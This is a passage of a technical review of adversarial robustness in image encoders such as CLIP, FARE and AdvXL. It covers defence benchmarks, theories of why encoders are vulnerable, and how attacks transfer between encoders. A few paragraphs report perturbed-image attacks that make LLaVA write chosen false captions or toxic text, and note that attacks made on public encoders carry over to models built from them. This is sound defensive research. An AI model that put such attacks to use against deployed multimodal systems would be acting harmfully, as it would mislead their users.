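ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. ΔCLIP's lead under attack is larger there than on ImageNet, which supports the claim that fine-tuning on ImageNet generalises poorly. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using attacks early in training, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the FARE and TeCoA models and was trained on different data at a higher resolution. ΔCLIP is still less accurate than CLIP on unattacked images. It scores 46.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead ordinary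 classifiers, compared with 77.5% for CLIP.

In a June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues put several robust encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B to test which ones carry their robustness over to a multimodal model. The AdvXL encoders in the table come from CLIP-style adversarial training on web-scale image–text data. The last column shows results under the study's stronger sequence of attacks.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | COCO captions, clean | 8/255, single APGD | 8/255, sequence |
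|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | Two epochs on ImageNet | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-G | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 108.4 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-L/14 | Web pairs only | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale multimodal adversarial pretraining is the critical factor. The last row is good evidence that this pretraining works, since that encoder has the same architecture as ordinary CLIP and nearly the same clean score. The evidence that the text matters is weaker, because the only encoder adversarially trained from scratch without text, the ViT-B/16, is also much smaller than the AdvXL encoders and was trained on far fewer images. The study doesn't include a large encoder adversarially trained on web images without text, which would separate the effect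 of text from that of scale.

Part of the gain over FARE may also come from the language model adapting to the AdvXL encoder. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's projector and language model on the AdvXL features, but they describe FARE as a plug-and-play method.

The final ImageNet stage seems to do harm. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, used AdvXL encoders that had been through that stage. On questions about text in images, its ViT-G version scored 24.3% before any attack, while ordinary CLIP scored 44.1%. In the 2026 study, an AdvXL ViT-H without the ImageNet stage scored 42.3%, close to CLIP's 42.9%.

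Adversarial training of the language side can't make up for an encoder that isn't robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the average clean caption score dropped from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the attack sequence was zero. Wang and colleagues report that their attempt "results in a completely crashed model". With the AdvXL ViT-L/14 as the encoder, the same training raised average accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2%.

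### Does the starting objective still matter?

The starting weights hardly mattered on NIGHTS, but that test used one short recipe and an easy task. Xu and colleagues ran a closer comparison on ImageNet, giving the same small ViT different starting weights and then the same 100 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning with one-step attacks.

One starting point was their own method, MIMIR, which adds an attacker to masked image modelling. The attacker changes the visible patches to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, and the network is trained to reconstruct the clean image. A penalty also discourages the features from retaining information about the attacked input, since some of that information describes the perturbation.

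| Starting point | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| MAE | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| MIMIR | 71.0% | 37.2% |

Adversarial training worked slightly better from MAE than from supervised training, although MAE was the least robust of five encoders when Huang and colleagues tested them with ordinary fine-tuning. An encoder's weakness under attack before adversarial training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will respond to that training. The range from random weights to MIMIR was only 5.8 points, while stronger attacks in fine-tuning and three times as many epochs raised MIMIR's score by 8.9 points, from 37.2% to 46.1%.

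*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers more starting points, adversarially fine-tuning 40 pretrained networks at 4/255 on six small datasets. It ranks them by combining their accuracy on clean images, ordinary corruptions and three kinds of AutoAttack. After 50 epochs, a supervised ConvNeXt-Base ranked first, and the same architecture with CLIP-style pretraining ranked fourth. Supervised networks had more chances to rank first, because the benchmark included 26 of them without adversarial pretraining and only four self-supervised and three CLIP-style ones.

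After only five epochs of fine-tuning, or with a linear classifier on frozen features, the top three networks had all been adversarially pretrained, but after 50 epochs the best such network ranked ninth. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that methods that update only a few weights fail or do much worse when they start from an ordinary pretrained model, and that CLIP's scale doesn't help. Long adversarial fine-tuning can create robustness that the pretrained network lacks, while light fine-tuning mostly has to preserve the robustness already there. This agrees with *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which found that adversarial fine-tuning contributed more than adversarial pretraining and usually worked best when it updated the whole network.

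The pretraining objective may still be useful as the loss for fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on its original task, matching attacked web images to their texts, whereas TeCoA classifies ImageNet images. Its average accuracy at 1/255 was 35.6%, or 38.4% with extra loss terms that keep the features and class scores stable. Both versions beat TeCoA, but they also used different training images, so the improvement could come from either the loss or the images.

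### Outside the trained budget

Robustness declines gradually as the attacker's budget grows. Hossain and Imteaj tested a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 on several zero-shot tasks.

| Dataset | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 56.5% | 34.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 65.5% | 30.0% | 12.0% |
| Flowers | 67.1% | 30.2% | 12.2% |

Limiting the perturbation differently than in training can also reduce the protection, though not always. When Croce and colleagues limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 3, the FARE version of DINO scored 73.2% on NIGHTS, about the same as under the pixel limit it had trained with. A FARE version of CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 65.4% under the pixel limit to 52.2%.

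Adversarial training makes a bigger difference against attacks that try to make the model write a particular sentence. With perturbations of up to 4/255, Hossain and Imteaj tried to make LLaVA write one of two false captions, using 20,000 steps per image. They succeeded on all 20 attempts when LLaVA used ordinary CLIP and on none when it used FARE. At 8/255, Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeeded against FARE, while the AdvXL ViT-L/14 still resisted them.

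FARE gave no protection against images perturbed by up to 16/255 to make a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA produce toxic text. Hossain and Imteaj made the images using another model, MiniGPT-4, and measured an average toxicity rate of 21.0% with FARE and 20.8% with ordinary CLIP.

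## Why do ordinary objectives leave the weakness in place?

Ordinary objectives leave encoders easy to attack because none of them limits how far a small, well-chosen change to the image can move the embedding. The weakness is therefore general, but at small perturbation budgets, a change that works against one encoder usually doesn't work against another. Two explanations from earlier sections, that contrastive losses spread embeddings too evenly and that MAE relies on fine detail, may account for differences between encoders, but not for a weakness that nearly all of them have.

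### How small changes add up

The effects of an attacker's changes to the pixel values add up, while those of random changes mostly cancel. If gᵢ is the rate at which the correct class's lead over a rival changes with pixel value i, an attack that changes each value by ε lowers that lead by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. If every gᵢ has the same magnitude, this is about 388 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size on a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

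Suppose the right class leads by 5 and a is 0.0085, so turning one colour value from zero to full brightness changes the lead by only 0.0085. At ε = 1/255, random noise changes the lead by about 0.013, while the attack changes it by 0.0085 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.0, enough to erase it.

Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the ratio. It is about 310 if the entries follow a bell curve, and 39 if only one entry in a hundred matters and those entries are equal.

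### Why the training loss doesn't prevent this

A loss on clean images depends on the outputs for those images and contains no term for Σ|gᵢ|. A linear score w·x shows what can happen. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training images:

w ← w − η Σₖ cₖxₖ

where η is the learning rate and cₖ depends on the error on image k. If no training image varies in some direction, no step changes the weights in that direction. They keep their random starting values there (unless weight decay shrinks them), and an attacker can use them.

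In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) study the gap between the number of pixel values in an image and the number of ways in which real images vary. They prove that when a two-layer network is trained on clean images, a larger gap makes it more vulnerable to changes that no real image would show, but doesn't affect its accuracy on ordinary images. This result applies only loosely to large encoders, because their training images vary at least slightly in almost every direction.

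Augmentation constrains an encoder's response in only a few directions. Small changes in cropping, colour and blur around any one image depend on perhaps ten numbers, so an encoder could be insensitive to all of them and still respond strongly in the other 150,518 or so directions. Real crops are large changes, so training on them constrains an encoder more than this count suggests, but it still doesn't involve a search for the most harmful direction.

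Noise does vary in every direction, but weak noise has little influence on training. In the example above, noise at 1/255 changed the lead by 0.013, which would barely affect the loss. Noise at 64/255 would change the lead by about 0.8. Training with strong noise therefore favors a smaller gradient, which may partly explain why diffusion models are an exception.

Cross-entropy can also hide the weakness on the training images. Its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain of the right answer, so training can shrink the gradient without making the class scores less sensitive to the pixels. The gradient is large again on a new image where the network is less certain.

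Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) observed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, as training went on, the average gradient fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Test accuracy was still improving late in training, while the networks became much easier to attack.

They also showed what adversarial training adds. For a small ε, averaging the loss on clean images and on images attacked in one step is approximately the same as minimising

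L + (ε/2) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Ordinary objectives lack this second term. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the penalty but no attacked images reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained with PGD. This is good evidence that large gradients cause much of the weakness, although the experiment used small convolutional networks.

### Does a larger image make it worse?

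Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that networks start out vulnerable and that the problem grows with image size. Their reasoning for a single neuron connected to d pixel values goes as follows:

1. Developers give the starting weights a variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps signals at a stable size from layer to layer.
2. A typical weight, and so a typical gradient entry, is then about 1/√d.
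3. An attack adds up d such entries and changes the output by about ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d.
4. Random noise changes it by about ε × √d × 1/√d, or ε, whatever the image size.

Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels a side makes √d, the square root of the number of inputs, seven times as large. The attack therefore becomes seven times as strong, while noise has the same effect as before. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they didn't account for weights getting smaller as the number of inputs increases.

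Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d rule for untrained networks of fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of their design. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, which both ResNet-50 and vision transformers have. To test the rule after training, the team enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Accuracy stayed the same, but the sum of the gradient entries grew in proportion to √d. PGD training weakened this trend, and strong PGD training removed it.

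Other researchers dispute whether the number of pixels is the real cause. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a b × b block. Ordinary networks became much easier to attack, but they proved that the best possible classifier does not, because a classifier can average each block back into one pixel, and averaging never increases the largest change to a pixel value. A robust solution for the small digits can therefore be adapted to the large ones, but ordinary training fails to find it.

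Another experiment compared classifiers on enlarged MNIST images (3,136 pixel values) and CIFAR-10 images (3,072), which are nearly the same size. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training, so the complexity of the images matters too.

Shafahi and colleagues are better known for a theorem that seems to make adversarial examples unavoidable. For images whose values lie between 0 and 1, and a class that a classifier assigns to less than half of all possible images, the chance that an image of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial version within Euclidean distance r is at least

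1 − U exp(−πr²) / (2πr)

where U is the highest probability density of the class. For a fixed average change per pixel value, r grows with the size of the image, so the bound approaches 100% if U stays moderate.

U becomes enormous for real photographs, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimated the volume that each class takes up among all possible images and found that it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. U is enormous because the class volume is so small. With a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ per value, the attack contributes only exp(−0.0003n) to the bound, so the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing.

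These estimates relied on dozens of altered copies of each photograph, which may have made the classes look too compact. But λ would have to be more than 2,000 times smaller for the bound to matter, so the theorem gives no reason to think robust encoders are impossible.

They then attacked classifiers for the same pictures at several resolutions. The two tasks were recognising 30 kinds of food and identifying which of ten AI generators had made a picture. The table gives the root-mean-square pixel change, on the 0–255 scale, needed to make a classifier mislabel 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

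| Task | Classifier | 64 pixels a side | 400 pixels a side | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Food | Frozen CLIP | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Food | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 4.53 | 1.92 | 2.4 |
| AI generator | ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 11.5 |
| AI generator | Frozen CLIP | 0.29 | 0.06 | 5.1 |

Larger pictures were easier to attack in every row, but the size of the effect depended on the task. The √d rule predicts a 6.25-fold reduction. The reduction was much smaller for the food classifiers and much larger for the ResNet-50 that tells AI generators apart. A rule based only on the network can't explain this difference. Larger versions of a photograph also contain more detail, and telling generators apart may depend on faint traces that are easy to disturb.

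CLIP's results are harder to interpret because its encoder receives every picture at 224 × 224 pixels. If the attacker changes the picture before it is resized, a small original has fewer values to change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the images or the networks are the cause.

Neither side of this dispute gives a reason to prefer one pretraining objective over another. The √d rule contains no term for the objective, and CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE all take images with at least 150,528 values.

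### Fragile features in the images

The gradient argument explains how an attack can work but not which patterns it uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argue that many of these patterns do help predict an image's class, although people overlook them.

Suppose there are two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f(x) that measures some pattern. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

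E[ y f(x) ] > 0

It is fragile if an attacker can cancel that relationship within the budget:

E[ min y f(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ] ≤ 0

A loss that rewards correct answers on clean images gives the network a reason to use every useful feature, including the fragile ones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the best-known experiment behind this idea. In that experiment, researchers changed each training image slightly so that a network classified it differently, then relabelled the image with the new class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. A new network trained on these images nevertheless learned to classify clean images correctly, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

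If fragile features are properties of the image data, a new objective will help only if it stops rewarding them. Training on captions and training on labels both reward patterns that help identify a cat, including fragile ones. Encoders trained on similar images should learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack on one should also work on another.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues challenge this account. They found that fragile features are much less useful for contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models than for supervised learning. Çağatan and colleagues take this as a sign that fragile features may not carry over between kinds of training, whereas robust ones do.

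This finding suggests that an MAE encoder doesn't rely on the same fragile features as a supervised network, but it may rely on others. If so, changing the objective would replace one weakness with another, and attacks would transfer well between encoders trained with the same objective but poorly between encoders trained with different ones.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition offers another explanation, based on how a network stores what it has learned. A network can represent more features than its layers have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ its strength, reading feature j from the network's activations h gives

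vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

When features overlap, the measured value of one includes interference from the others. This interference is usually small because few features are active in any one image. An attacker can shift many features slightly, raising some and lowering others so that the interference adds up. If 200 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, shifting each by 0.05 in the right direction changes the target's measured value by 1.0.

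In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and also tested whether making a network robust changes its superposition. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition, and that interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

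Their evidence from real networks is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations into separate features, on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But researchers can't yet set the amount of superposition in these networks, so the results don't show that superposition causes the weakness in real networks.

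*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) derives the attack that should work best on a small linear network. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension per class, so that no features had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

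Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced the features through a narrow layer just before the classifier. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Overlap between classes therefore explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for its classes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

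Larger DINOv2 encoders have longer embeddings but were hardly more robust, so widening the embedding doesn't obviously fix the weakness either. This doesn't rule out superposition as the cause, because a larger encoder may also store more features.

The explanations make different predictions about a change of objective.

| Explanation | Effect of changing the objective | Transfer of attacks |
|---|---|---|
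| Unlimited gradients | None, unless the new loss limits sensitivity | No clear prediction |
| Fragile features in the images | Small if the new loss rewards the same patterns | High between encoders trained on similar images |
| Features specific to one kind of training | Replaces one weakness with another | High within a kind of training, low between kinds |
| Superposition | Helps only if features overlap less | High if encoders arrange features alike |

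Stevinson and colleagues tested the last prediction on their artificial networks. When features in the data were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

### Do attacks transfer between objectives?

Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks transfer substantially between encoders trained in different ways. They ran embedding attacks at 16/255 and tested the resulting images on two larger encoders, each with a linear classifier for cat and dog breeds. SWAG is an encoder trained with weak supervision, and "Two CLIPs" refers to an attack computed jointly on two OpenCLIP models.

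| Encoder used to make the attack | Accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-L | Accuracy of SWAG ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIPs | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| SWAG ViT-B | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIPs and DINOv2 ViT-B | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIPs and SWAG ViT-B | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Perturbations made on the two CLIP models damaged the large SWAG encoder almost as much as those made on a smaller SWAG model. But transfer wasn't symmetrical, since DINOv2 perturbations reduced SWAG to 14.7%, while SWAG perturbations left DINOv2 at 70.3%. In a separate test, random noise at 16/255 had little effect on the CLIP models, so the large perturbation budget alone doesn't explain the damage.

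Combining different kinds of encoder made attacks stronger, even against the original kind. Perturbations made on the two CLIP models reduced other CLIP models' average accuracy on the same pet images to 7.9%. Adding a DINOv2 encoder to the attack reduced it further, to 4.0%. This is evidence that CLIP and DINOv2 share some sensitive directions, since a direction that affected only DINOv2 would have used up part of the perturbation budget without lowering CLIP's accuracy.

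The choice of source model can matter more than the objective. When the source was a single CLIP model, perturbations from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 left the other CLIP models at 57.6% on average, while those from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 left them at 16.4%.

### Smaller perturbations carry over less

Pulfer and colleagues found much less transfer with a smaller distortion, a root mean square of about 2.55 on the 0–255 scale. They made perturbations for each of 18 self-supervised encoders and tested them on all the others. The table shows results for four ViT-B encoders on Imagenette under the attack aimed at the classifier.

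| Perturbation made for | DINO | DINOv2 | MAE | MSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 85.0% | 90.5% | 71.5% | 85.8% |
| DINO | 5.7% | 87.2% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | 83.3% | 4.4% | 68.3% | 84.8% |
| MAE | 82.2% | 89.2% | 5.9% | 83.5% |
| MSN | 52.7% | 87.9% | 57.5% | 5.2% |

Every encoder failed under its own attack, but only some pairs shared much of the weakness. DINO and MSN, which both match embeddings across views, lost more than 30 points to each other's perturbations. Perturbations made for iBOT also reduced DINO to 57.6%. MAE and CAE, which both reconstruct masked images, showed a similar link. Perturbations made for CAE cut MAE to 44.0% but left DINO at 81.9%.

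These results count against the idea that the images alone determine which fragile features an encoder learns. DINO and MAE were trained on the same ImageNet images, yet MAE's perturbations lowered DINO's score by only 2.8 points. The results fit Li and colleagues' finding better, although transfer isn't equal in both directions, since DINO's perturbations lowered MAE's score by 17.3 points.

The objective alone doesn't determine which perturbations harm an encoder either. DINOv2 combines the main ideas of DINO and iBOT, but it still scored 87.2% under DINO's perturbations and 85.7% under iBOT's. DINOv2 learned from a different and much larger set of images, and it uses 14-pixel patches, while the other ViT-B encoders usually use 16-pixel ones. Either difference could have changed which perturbations are harmful. Even within the DINOv2 family, the ViT-L version still scored 71.8% under perturbations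 made for the ViT-B version.

### A shared weakness with different cheapest attacks

Larger distortions and better attack methods bring the two sets of results closer together. Pulfer and colleagues attacked iBOT's embeddings with ordinary PGD and with SIA, at a root mean square distortion of about 6.4.

| Target encoder | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| MSN ViT-B | 75.1% | 17.9% |
| MAE ViT-B | 49.5% | 13.5% |
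| DINOv2 ViT-B | 85.5% | 39.2% |

The distortion was the same in both columns, so iBOT shared far more sensitive directions with the other encoders than PGD showed. PGD exploits whatever works best on iBOT, including quirks no other encoder has. SIA probably removes many of those quirks by averaging over altered copies of each image. Inkawhich and colleagues also varied the images during the attack and used a larger budget, which would help explain why they saw more transfer.

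A simple calculation shows why the budget matters so much. Suppose the gradients of encoders A and B point in partly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of ρ. A perturbation of Euclidean length r that follows A's gradient changes B's score by about

r ρ ‖g_B‖

where g_B is B's gradient. That is the fraction ρ of what a direct attack on B would achieve. If ρ is 0.2, the attacker needs five times the length. Such a perturbation would look harmless to B at a small budget and still be about 78 times as effective as random noise, for which ρ is typically 1/388.

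Encoders trained with different objectives share some weaknesses, but each also has directions of its own in which a smaller change is enough to fool it. An attacker who has the encoder's weights can exploit those directions with very small perturbations, while one without them has to rely on the shared directions and make larger changes. This fits Yang and Zhou's finding that a ResNet-50 recognised almost nothing of the target in perturbations made on ordinary CLIP or SigLIP.

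Sharing weights links two models' weaknesses much more closely than sharing an objective does. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from public self-supervised encoders and compared about 20,000 pairs of attacking and target models. An embedding attack that used only the public encoder beat a strong attack that sent queries to the finished classifier, and it often came close to an attack with full access. Such attacks don't survive every kind of further training. Perturbations made on the original DINOv2 no longer worked on Pulfer and colleagues' fully fine-tuned version. But a developer who changes a public encoder only slightly keeps most of its specific weaknesses, and an attacker can find them in the public version.
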